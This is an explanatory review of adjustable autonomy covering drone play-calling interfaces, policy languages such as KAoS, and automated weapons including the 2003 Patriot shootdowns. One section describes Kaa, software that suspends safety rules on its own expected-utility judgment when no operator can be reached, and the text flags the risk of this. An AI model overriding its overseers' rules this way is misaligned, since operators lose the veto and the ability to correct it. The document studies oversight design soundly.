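Delegation involves a trade-off among the machine's competence, the operator's workload, and the unpredictability of the result. Handing over a larger task saves the operator work if the machine can do it well. But the operator then makes fewer of the decisions, so they know less about what will happen.

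The road search is a small example of this. An operator might expect each drone to search half the road, and would be puzzled to see the second one fly past the halfway point without searching. Requiring an even split would prevent the surprise, but it takes one more instruction and lengthens the search from 64 minutes to 72. The second drone would also reach the bridge after 56 minutes, so the planner would have to report that the even split and the deadline are incompatible.

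A more competent machine isn't necessarily more predictable. A planner that considers more options will find better plans, including ones the operator would never have thought of. A better interface can help, for example by showing the uneven split on the map before launch, so that the operator gets a warning without having to plan the search.

In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) argues that having a machine explain everything it does can't work in most circumstances, because following all of its actions and reasons would use up the mental effort the automation was supposed to save. Miller proposes using the delegation to decide what the machine should communicate. If the operator has asked for a photograph of a bridge by a certain time, a threat to that deadline is worth reporting, but a small correction for wind probably isn't.

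### Experiments with plays

An early version of Playbook was built for RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two teams of robots. In three experiments, participants supervised up to eight robots. Depending on the condition, they could call plays, steer individual robots between waypoints, or do both.

In the first experiment, the delegation interface led to more wins and shorter games when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a command could go to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight, since having more ways to give instructions helps only while the operator has time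 to choose among them.

A later experiment gave less clear-cut results. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) tested six pairs of men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week. None had flown a drone or served in the military. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones. One person watched a building entrance in a city and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, fire on those that turned out to be armed, and answer chat messages.

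The pairs worked in three ways: by manual control, with tools that helped them manage the cameras, and with three plays. One play was for watching chosen points, one was for searching a route much as in the road example, and one was for locking the cameras on a target and preparing the weapon, which the person still had to fire.

| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
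| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Accuracy in firing on armed vehicles | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to fire on an armed vehicle in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score, out of 1 | 0.616 | 0.475 | 0.662 |

Plays roughly halved the time needed to fire on an armed vehicle in the city and improved the marking of civilian vehicles. But the overall score was not significantly higher than with manual control, and participants' workload ratings did not differ between the three conditions. Participants answered fewer chat messages with plays, though they answered faster than with manual control. With only six pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest overall benefit. Still, the results suggest that plays help with the tasks they were designed for but don't reliably free up attention for other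 tasks.

The participants' opinions did not match their performance. They rated the camera tools and the plays equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, even though they scored worst with the tools.

### Larger control stations

Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argued in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that a delegation interface should aim for all the flexibility a human supervisor has. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's FLEX-IT project pursued this by adding levels of control below plays, so an operator could call a play for one drone and steer another more directly.

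Its successor, IMPACT, let one operator manage air, ground and sea-surface vehicles defending a simulated military base. The operator could choose just the type of play and its location, and the software worked out the rest. For example, if the play was to watch a building from the air, an intelligent agent recommended a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and similar factors, and another algorithm planned the route.

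*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017), an overview of a symposium on the project, reports favourable evaluation results. But IMPACT combined plays with automatic vehicle selection, route planning and recommended courses of action, so a good result for the whole station doesn't show how much the plays contributed.

Similar commands can also direct much larger groups. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which one operator issued tactics that the vehicles carried out autonomously. The operator could manage the swarm, but the mental demands at critical moments were higher than they should have been. One difficulty was that vehicles blocked one another. Calling a tactic for 100 vehicles may take no longer than calling one for two, but the tactic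 can go wrong in many more ways.

### When delegating is more trouble than it's worth

The main objection is that delegating is itself work, because the operator has to find the right play, fill in its details and check the plan. Miller accepts that delegation can create more work than it saves, as happens with a badly trained subordinate, and says that careful design and testing have to prevent this. Workload rose slightly in the second RoboFlag experiment and ratings did not change in Fern's, so the concern is real. Plays are most likely to be worth the effort of setting them up when tasks are long or frequent.

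Plays can also fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The planner can report that a drone lacks the range for a trip because the task model includes range. If the model includes nothing about smoke, the planner will approve a route through smoke. Operators can fall back on smaller tasks in the tree, but these may not fit either. In principle, Playbook's users could define a completely new play, but Miller's prototype did not yet allow it.

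Three experiments for the US Army examined "non-optimal play environments", in which operators have no suitable play or only a poorly fitting one. The researchers wanted to know whether relying on plays made operators complacent, out of practice or too trusting of the automation. Fern and colleagues count this work among several studies in which plays improved performance and workload compared with manual control or automation of single drones. But plays could improve performance overall and still worsen it in the rare cases where none fits, which may matter most.

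There is better evidence that people can make up for a planner's weaknesses if they stay involved. Cummings, How and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, note that automated planners can be brittle when something unexpected happens. In their experiment, people guided such planners by setting goals for a network of vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. Their guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. This fits the division of labour in the road search, where the operator notices that a stranded car matters and the planner works out where the second drone should start.

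### Delegating in ordinary language

Delegation would be easier if operators could just say what they wanted. One difficulty is checking that the software has interpreted their instructions correctly. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes an Air Force tool called SPEC for this purpose. An operator wrote mission requirements in English, and the tool converted them into temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must happen and in what order. A requirement might be that a drone always inspects a bridge before a convoy crosses it. A program called a model checker could then search the possible states of the system for any that broke the requirement.

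The developers focused on convoy escort because there were too many possible drone missions to cover at once. They wanted operators to benefit from model checking without having to learn temporal logic, which is difficult for novices. But a model checker only tests the requirements it receives, so a plan that crosses a hospital's helicopter pad will pass if the operator forgets to mention the pad.

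Vendors of newer commercial systems say operators can instruct them in freer language. Independent Robotics' product page *DEFENSE* describes a system called IMPAC that turns an operator's spoken intent into a mission with checkpoints. The company also advertises continuous replanning, limits on autonomy and an auditable record of the system's reasoning. These are the vendor's own descriptions, without test results showing how often the software misunderstands an instruction.

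Speaking saves people from searching through menus, but menus also show people what they have left out. Playbook's airfield play would not proceed without a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. A spoken instruction such as "Search the road with two drones" sounds complete even without a landing place for the second drone. Software that accepts such an instruction has to detect the omission and, before the drones take off, either ask the operator about it or show what it has assumed.

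## How do written policies bound what an agent may do?

If a drone operator forgets to mention a hospital's helicopter pad, the flight plan may cross it. A standing rule against flying over the pad would prevent this, whoever planned the mission. Programmers could build the rule into the flight software, but then a safety manager could not change it without a new version of the software. A company with drones from several suppliers would also have to persuade each supplier to add the rule, and trust them to do it correctly.

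Managers of large computer networks had a similar problem, because their systems had to adapt to new requirements while running. In *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari trace policy-based management to research on such systems in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The idea was to keep rules separate from the programs they govern, so that an administrator could change what a program may do without rewriting its code or needing its cooperation.

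Enforcing a policy without the program's cooperation matters most when the program is a software agent. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues warn in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* that an agent working without constant supervision can do severe damage if it is buggy or malicious. An outside check can block a harmful action even if nobody knows how the agent arrived at it.

A play describes what the drone should do, while a policy forbids some actions, requires a few others and leaves the rest to the drone. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) quotes a comparison that Sheridan took from two other researchers, in which a traveller with a map copes better with surprises than one with a list of directions.

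### Four kinds of rule

KAoS is a policy system that Bradshaw, Uszok and their colleagues developed at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, with money from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. It has four kinds of policy, shown here with rules for the survey drone:

- A positive authorization permits an action: the drone may photograph roads.
- A negative authorization forbids one: the drone may not come within 30 metres of a person without the operator's approval.
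- A positive obligation requires an action: the drone must report its position every ten minutes.
- A negative obligation waives a requirement: the drone need not report while it is charging.

Each policy specifies the class of actions it controls, its priority number, the time of its last update and where the system should enforce it. An obligation also has a trigger, the event that brings it into force. The author can attach a reason for the policy or a penalty for breaking it.

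KAoS expresses all this in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. In the drone's ontology, an injured person would be a kind of person, so a rule about people would cover injured people without mentioning them. A theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions, works out which actions each rule covers. The core ontology had 79 classes in the version Uszok and colleagues describe, and developers add their own for each application. Administrators can use a graphical tool instead of writing in the formal language, and its menus show only the choices that fit the selected agent and action.

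### From the administrator's screen to the machine

When an administrator approves a new policy, KAoS checks it against the existing ones and sends it to a program called a guard on each machine it applies to. The guard passes it to an enforcer, which controls a particular type of action. On the survey drone, an enforcer for movement would work like this:

1. It intercepts each movement command from the flight software.
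2. It describes the command in the ontology's terms, including which drone is moving, what it is approaching and whether the operator has approved.
3. It compares the description with the policies stored on board.
4. It lets the command through or blocks it.

The flight software needs no information about the enforcer. But somebody has to write an enforcer for each type of action and each type of machine, which Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) describe in *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* as a non-trivial task that requires a deep understanding of both. The graphical tool lists only actions for which an enforcer is available, to avoid giving administrators a false sense of security.

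Storing policies on the machine makes the checks faster and lets them continue if the connection to the central directory fails. Uszok and colleagues say the worst effect of such a failure is that the directory temporarily can't notify enforcers of changes. That could be serious for a drone in the field, because the old rules would still bind it but nobody could adjust its autonomy from outside by sending new ones.

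Obligations are harder to enforce, because blocking commands can't make an agent do something. Uszok and colleagues give the example of an agent that must report its status every five minutes. A monitor can detect a missing report and try to fix the problem, or impose a sanction such as reducing the agent's permissions. The 2003 version of their system could represent obligations but did not yet enforce them.

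### Two other policy languages

Ponder, a policy language from Imperial College London, was designed for managing networks and distributed systems. Sloman's *Trust and Security Policy Specification for Internet Applications* lists its four basic types of policy as authorisation, refrain, obligation and delegation. *The Ponder policy specification language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2001) describes obligations as rules triggered by events. Ponder can also group rules into roles, so that whoever takes over a position also takes over its rights and duties. Tonti and colleagues give a typical Ponder rule, which lets professors read their students' exercise files from 7 am to 7 pm on weekdays.

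Rei has equivalents of KAoS's four kinds of policy, which it calls rights, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. Its distinctive feature is a set of messages that agents can use to delegate, request, cancel or revoke rights among themselves. For instance, one drone could give another its permission to enter an area without an administrator rewriting the rules.

Tonti and colleagues compared Ponder, Rei and KAoS by writing the same rule in each: professors could send students their grades only in encrypted form and after the director's approval. All three could express the rule, but in Ponder the author had to know the exact name and programming interface of the communication channel, and the compiled policy could not change while the system was running. Rei could determine whether an action was allowed but could not stop a forbidden one. KAoS needed by far the longest and least readable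 text, though its graphical tool hides it.

The comparison came largely from KAoS's own developers. In *A Review of Trust Management, Security and Privacy Policy Languages*, De Coi and Olmedilla (2008) consider it more an argument for ontologies than a comparison. Still, the differences in enforcement and in changing rules at runtime are factual, and both matter greatly for adjustable autonomy. Ponder's successor, Ponder2, later gained its own interpreter and enforcement services, while Bradshaw and colleagues found no sign of further work on Rei after 2005.

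### Autonomy as overlapping sets of actions

KAoS's designers also used policies to say more exactly what an adjustment of autonomy changes. Jung and colleagues start from all the actions that the ontology describes and pick out several overlapping sets:

- Possible actions are those that some agent could conceivably carry out in the present circumstances.
- Achievable actions are those within a particular agent's abilities and resources. It can achieve some independently and others only jointly with someone else.
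- Permitted actions are those that the authorization policies allow.
- Obligatory actions are those that the obligation policies require.

The actions available to an agent are those that are both possible and permitted. This builds on the distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. What an agent can achieve depends on its self-sufficiency, and policies limit its self-directedness. Different adjustments therefore change different sets:

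| Adjustment | Example | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a permission | Let the drone fly within 15 metres of people | Permitted actions |
| Drop an obligation | Stop requiring photographs of every bridge | Obligatory actions, and achievable ones if this saves battery |
| Provide help | Send a second drone to relay radio signals | Jointly achievable actions |
| Change the surroundings | Clear a blocked landing site | Possible actions |

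Jung and colleagues want permitted actions to stay within what the agent is likely to achieve. In these terms, over-trust means permitting a drone to do more than it can achieve, and under-reliance means permitting it to do less.

The account also shows how autonomy can change without anyone adjusting it. If the radio link fails, the drone can no longer report to the operator, though it is still required to. The policies still permit it to approach a person if it has approval, but it can't get that approval. The drone therefore has fewer available actions under the same policies.

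### A lost link and an injured person

Suppose the survey drone must follow two of the rules above. It may not come within 30 metres of a person without approval, and it must report every ten minutes. It loses its radio link behind a hill, and its camera then detects an injured person.

KAoS detects a conflict between policies when an action is both permitted and forbidden, both required and waived, or both required and forbidden. It would find no conflict between these two rules, because one is about movement and the other about communication, so no action falls under both. The drone could obey both by flying back into radio range to report and ask for approval, but it would have to leave the injured person alone, perhaps for a long time.

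A real conflict arises if a rescue coordinator has added a third rule that morning, requiring any drone with a first-aid kit to fly to an injured person and drop the kit beside them. The survey drone is carrying a kit, so the rules now both require and forbid it to fly up to an injured person without approval. KAoS would detect this conflict when the coordinator entered the rule, hours before the link failed.

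KAoS originally settled conflicts between policies in favor of the one with the higher priority number or, if the numbers were equal, the one updated more recently. If a safety rule and a coordinator's newer rule both had priority 5, the coordinator's rule would win. Recency is a poor reason to override a safety rule, and KAoS can instead refer the conflict to an administrator.

Once it has ranked the two rules, KAoS can harmonise them, which means changing the lower-ranked one as little as possible. It treats each rule as a combination of ranges. Suppose the lower-ranked rule covers the drones A₁, the people B₁ and the approval states C₁, and the higher-ranked one covers A₂, B₂ and C₂. What remains of the lower-ranked rule is:

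(A₁ \ A₂) × B₁ × C₁ ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₂) × (B₁ \ B₂) × C₁ ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₂) × (B₁ ∩ B₂) × (C₁ \ C₂)

Here A₁ \ A₂ is the set of drones that only the lower-ranked rule covers, and A₁ ∩ A₂ is the set that both rules cover. If the safety rule ranks lower, its first part forbids drones without a kit from approaching anyone without approval. The second part forbids drones with a kit from approaching uninjured people without approval. The third is empty because the rescue rule applies with or without approval. If the safety rule ranks higher, the rescue rule shrinks to one part, which requires drones with a kit to approach injured people once the operator has approved.

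An administrator could also delete a rule, change the priorities, or write an exception by hand. Here is how four resolutions would affect the operator:

| Resolution | Link working | Link down | Operator's authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rule ranks higher | Drone asks before approaching | Drone stays away | Keeps the veto but can't approve anything while the link is down |
| Rescue rule ranks higher | Drone drops the kit without asking | Drone drops the kit without asking | Loses the veto over approaches to injured people |
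| Administrator deletes the safety rule | Drone may approach anyone without asking | Drone may approach anyone without asking | Loses the veto over all approaches |
| Administrator adds an exception after two minutes without a link | Drone asks before approaching | Drone waits two minutes, then drops the kit | Keeps the veto while the link works |

The second resolution, harmonising the rules, takes away more authority than the emergency requires. It applies whether or not the link is working, so the operator loses the veto even when able to answer. The exception avoids this, but its author has to anticipate lost links and write them into the rule. While the link is down, the decision then rests with that author, who made it without seeing the person or drone involved.

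The reporting rule needs an exception too. An administrator could waive it while the link is down and give the waiver a higher priority. Otherwise a monitor would record the missing reports as violations, and a sanction that reduced the drone's permissions would make matters worse.

### Kaa: software that adjusts the policies

If nobody wrote an exception and nobody can reach the drone, software could still change the rules. *Kaa* (2005) extends KAoS with a component that can do this, called Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy). Kaa can adjust the permissions and obligations themselves, whereas Friday, the office assistant from the Electric Elves project, looked for the best strategy within the prohibitions its user had set.

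Bradshaw and colleagues describe two main occasions for using Kaa: when the present arrangement has failed or is likely to fail, and when no competent and authorised person is available to change it. Kaa then uses an influence diagram, a graph that links decisions to uncertain facts and to the value of the outcomes, to compare the expected utility of several adjustments with that of making no change. The adjustments can include changing a permission or an obligation, acquiring a new capability, or altering the situation so that other actions become possible. If an adjustment is better than no change, Kaa puts it into effect.

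As an example with invented numbers, suppose the drone dropping the kit is worth 20 if the person is injured and −10 if the camera is mistaken, because the drone would have flown close to someone for nothing. Based on the camera, there is an 80% chance that the person is injured, so suspending the safety rule is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14. If Kaa keeps the rule, there is a 50% chance that the link returns in time for the operator to make the right decision, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8. Kaa would therefore suspend the rule. It would keep the rule only if the chance of the link returning in time were above 87.5%.

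But if the camera is overconfident and the true chance of injury is 30%, suspending the rule is worth −1 and keeping it is worth 3. Methods for deciding when to ask have the same weakness, but a mistake can do more damage here because the rule may exist to guard against the machine's poor judgement.

As a safeguard, the designers require such adjustments to respect absolute constraints set by administrators. In principle, KAoS could also express limits on Kaa as ordinary policies, since its ontology treats approving or changing a policy as an action. An administrator might let Kaa waive reports but not change rules about people. People would then still decide which rules Kaa may change, though not always when it changes them.

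### Demonstrations for defence and NASA

Uszok and colleagues list several projects that used KAoS. In CoAX, a DARPA-sponsored experiment, software agents represented the members of a military coalition, and KAoS managed the coalition's structure and policies. A companion system called Nomads limited the computing resources that untrusted agents could use, to keep them from overloading the others. Another DARPA programme, Ultra*Log, aimed to keep military logistics software working during cyberattacks or network failures.

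The NASA work was closer to the drone example. The researchers studied how policies could govern teamwork and adjustable autonomy for the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized flying robot meant to work alongside astronauts inside a spacecraft.

These projects showed that one policy system could be adapted to very different kinds of agent. The performance figures from Uszok and colleagues and Jung and colleagues, however, measure speed. On a 1.2-gigahertz Pentium III computer, the 2003 version resolved conflicts in a fraction of a second, but entering a new policy into the theorem prover typically took about ten times as long, and the developers did not yet fully understand why. By 2004, adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds and a query took a few milliseconds.

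This is fast enough for an administrator to change rules during a mission. It doesn't show whether administrators wrote rules that matched their intentions, whether agents caused fewer accidents, or whether operators understood what the agents were allowed to do. An experiment could test these questions by giving some operators adjustable policies and others fixed limits, then breaking the link or adding a conflicting rule. In their later review, Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that policy management still had no real large-scale deployment, though they counted XACML, a language mainly for controlling access to data and services, among the most widely used in its field.

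### Gaps, conflicts and bad information

Policy authors can't foresee every action, so KAoS gives each group of agents a default that either permits or forbids any action the rules don't cover. Tonti and colleagues call the first default democracy and the second tyranny. With a default, the enforcer can decide every case, though it may decide wrongly. Forbidding unlisted actions works well if doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for an agent that sends messages. It works badly for a drone with a dying battery, which will eventually come down somewhere worse if no rule permits an emergency landing in a field.

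Jung and colleagues describe tools that help authors find gaps in a policy before they cause problems. An administrator can ask whether a particular action would be allowed, which obligations it would create, or what would make a forbidden action acceptable. The tools help only with cases the administrator thinks to ask about.

The conflict checker also has limits. Jung and colleagues describe a group of agents under two rules, one against communicating with each other and one against communicating with anyone else. Both are prohibitions, so they don't conflict, but together they leave the agents unable to communicate. The designers hoped that a later version would warn administrators about such combinations. Some problems appear only when the system runs, such as when two obligations together need more battery power than a drone has left. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts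 remain hard to detect when arbitrary conditions restrict where policies apply.

Ranking the policies is difficult too. Bradshaw and colleagues report that people struggled to assign meaningful priority numbers, especially when combining many policies from different sources. The developers responded by letting administrators state their reasons for precedence directly. For example, an administrator's policies can override a user's, newer policies can override older ones, and prohibitions can override permissions. This is closer to how people think, and it would let a safety manager make the rule about approaching people outrank anything a rescue coordinator adds later. But these reasons can conflict, as when a user's policy is newer than an administrator's, so someone still has to decide which reason takes precedence.

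Perhaps the hardest problem is that a rule can depend on something the machine can't recognise. If the KAoS enforcer lacks a detail it needs, it cautiously assumes that a prohibition applies and that a permission does not. A drone that can't tell whether a warm shape is a person will therefore stay away. The harmonised rules let it approach only injured people without approval, so it will also stay away if it can't tell whether someone is injured.

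This protects against gaps in the information but not against errors. If the camera software identifies a person as a sheep, the enforcer has a complete description, finds no rule against approaching sheep and lets the drone continue. Bradshaw and colleagues note that less reliable information about the situation makes any decision based on it riskier. A policy's author can partly compensate by basing rules on things the machine measures well. A ban on flying below 30 metres anywhere in the valley would depend on an altimeter instead of a camera, but it would also prevent the drone from delivering the first-aid kit.

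## How do armed forces set and limit the independence of weapons and aircraft?

The crew of a US Navy destroyer control their air defences with rules much like the safety manager's rule about approaching people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those that threaten the fleet. Its operators enter these rules as doctrine statements, each of which sets conditions and the action the system takes automatically when a target meets them. A hypothetical statement might have the system engage anything that flies below 100 metres, approaches the ship faster than sound and doesn't answer a friend-or-foe signal.

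Speed is the main reason for working this way. *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a conversation with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan at CSIS, a Washington research institute, traces Aegis to the threat of many anti-ship missiles attacking a group of ships almost simultaneously. The Navy knew its 1950s and 1960s weapons couldn't cope with that.

In the more manual Aegis modes, sailors decide on each launch. In Auto-Special, the most automatic mode, the ship fires at any target that meets the active doctrine statements unless the crew stop it. The captain approves these statements and decides when to activate them, so people exercise most of their judgement before an attack. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a naval training text, describes a simpler choice on the Ship Self-Defense System, another shipboard system, which can either recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode,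 fire weapons, jam the attacker and launch decoys by itself.

### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile that is already in flight. The two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

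When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in a lower and much busier part of the sky, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. It then cut crews' training and experience while relying more on the automation.

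Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's design is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing. Operators could switch the mode on and stop a shot, but they had few other ways to influence an engagement. Aegis crews, by contrast, can narrow the conditions under which their system fires.

### The 2003 shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry and describes what happened:

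1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
2. The battery sent a friend-or-foe signal. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because of a power failure that its crew didn't know about.
3. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated a missile coming straight at them.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

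The British inquiry found that the programmed criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The battery also lacked the codes for a second friend-or-foe check. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew knew little about the surrounding airspace beyond what their own display showed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

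According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, so a person made the final decision. Having a person decide gave little protection because the crew had almost no evidence independent of the machine's and no time to look for any.

Commanders responded by adding a safeguard. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave them a second look at each target. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to a command to fire. The Patriot missile's own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the missile destroyed it, killing the pilot.

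Because the batteries were in automatic mode, only the launcher setting was preventing the weapon from firing, and changing that setting fired it. The officer either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the shot, which Hawley considers unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Investigators in the United States also examined causes other than the actions of individual crews. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of other aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) described the operating protocol as largely automatic and poorly suited to the war in Iraq. It called for more operator control, better information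 sharing between air defence systems and repairs to the friend-or-foe system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

The board's figures help explain why the protocol fitted so badly. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so it shot down about one for every 20,000. But the two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. Using an automatic mode can therefore be reasonable under heavy attack but reckless when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even if the software performs identically.

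The same war also provides evidence in favor of automation. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. The Army later added oversight to the chain of command and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley still thinks their training is too short, and argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

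### When the aircraft takes over from the pilot

The automatic ground collision avoidance system in the F-16 fighter can briefly overrule the pilot, whereas Patriot's designers gave people a veto over the machine. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have passed out in a hard turn. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the system flies the aircraft itself.

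An automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored terrain map and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery now. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how late the system takes over. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height each second. If rolling upright takes one second and the pull-up uses another 470 metres, the recovery needs about 650 metres. With a safety margin of 50 metres, the system takes over at about 700 metres, four seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground.

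The system is designed to wait that long so that it rarely interferes with intentional low flying, since a pilot in full control would normally have pulled up already. If it acted earlier, it would annoy pilots and give them a reason to switch it off. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014 and by the early 2020s had credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona.

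Avoiding collisions with the ground is about as favourable a case for machine control as one could find. The system only has to calculate whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, which it can do with a map and some physics, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. A weapon, however, has to identify an object and who might be near it, and nobody can undo a mistaken shot.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

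The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

| Class | What people decide beforehand | What the operator can still change | Approval by senior officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | The individual target or specific group of targets | Varies; with a fire-and-forget missile, possibly nothing | Not required if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
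| Operator-supervised autonomous | When and where to activate it, and for what kind of target | Can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | Required, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses |
| Other autonomous | When and where to activate it, and for what kind of target | Possibly nothing after activation | Required, except for some non-lethal uses |

This classification depends on who chooses the target, so it doesn't always reflect how much control the operator has afterwards. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if nobody can recall it. A supervised air defence system chooses targets itself, so it counts as autonomous even though an operator can stop it.

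All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define which levels are appropriate. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that officials often cite a US requirement for a human in the loop, though no such requirement exists. Under the directive, reviewers consider both how commanders plan to use a weapon and how they employ it, so the judgement can come before launch, when a commander chooses the area, the time limit and the kind of target.

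Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the phrase has also been central to the US position at the United Nations and that the 2023 revision did not change it. The revision did soften the wording on testing. Measures that were meant to "ensure" a weapon works as intended are now meant to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

Autonomous weapons that need senior approval go through two reviews. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the vice chairman and two under secretaries check whether tests and training have shown that the plans work. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military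 need.

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, so its developers can't avoid review by promising that crews will usually choose the more restricted mode. Commanders also need approval before they modify a weapon that was exempt from review or use it in a new way that would need review.

The exemptions are broad, however. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. Patriot's use in 2003 appears to qualify, because operators supervised it and its software had classified both targets as missiles. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended targets, so it offers no protection when the weapon misidentifies one. Other parts of the directive do address the failures of 2003. For example, a weapon's interface must show clearly which actions the operator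 has to perform and which the system will take, information that Patriot's crews badly needed when they made their launchers ready.

It is hard to judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers rejected or changed a design.

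### A policy under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered an annual review. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and take corrective action. Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change.

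A larger disagreement is about what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover the software that assigns targets to drones. A drone that attacks only the targets it receives might look semi-autonomous, even if another program chose all of them. The directive's test already depends on whether an operator selects the target, so a strict reading would count this arrangement as autonomous, but people tend to apply the definition to the object that carries the explosive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

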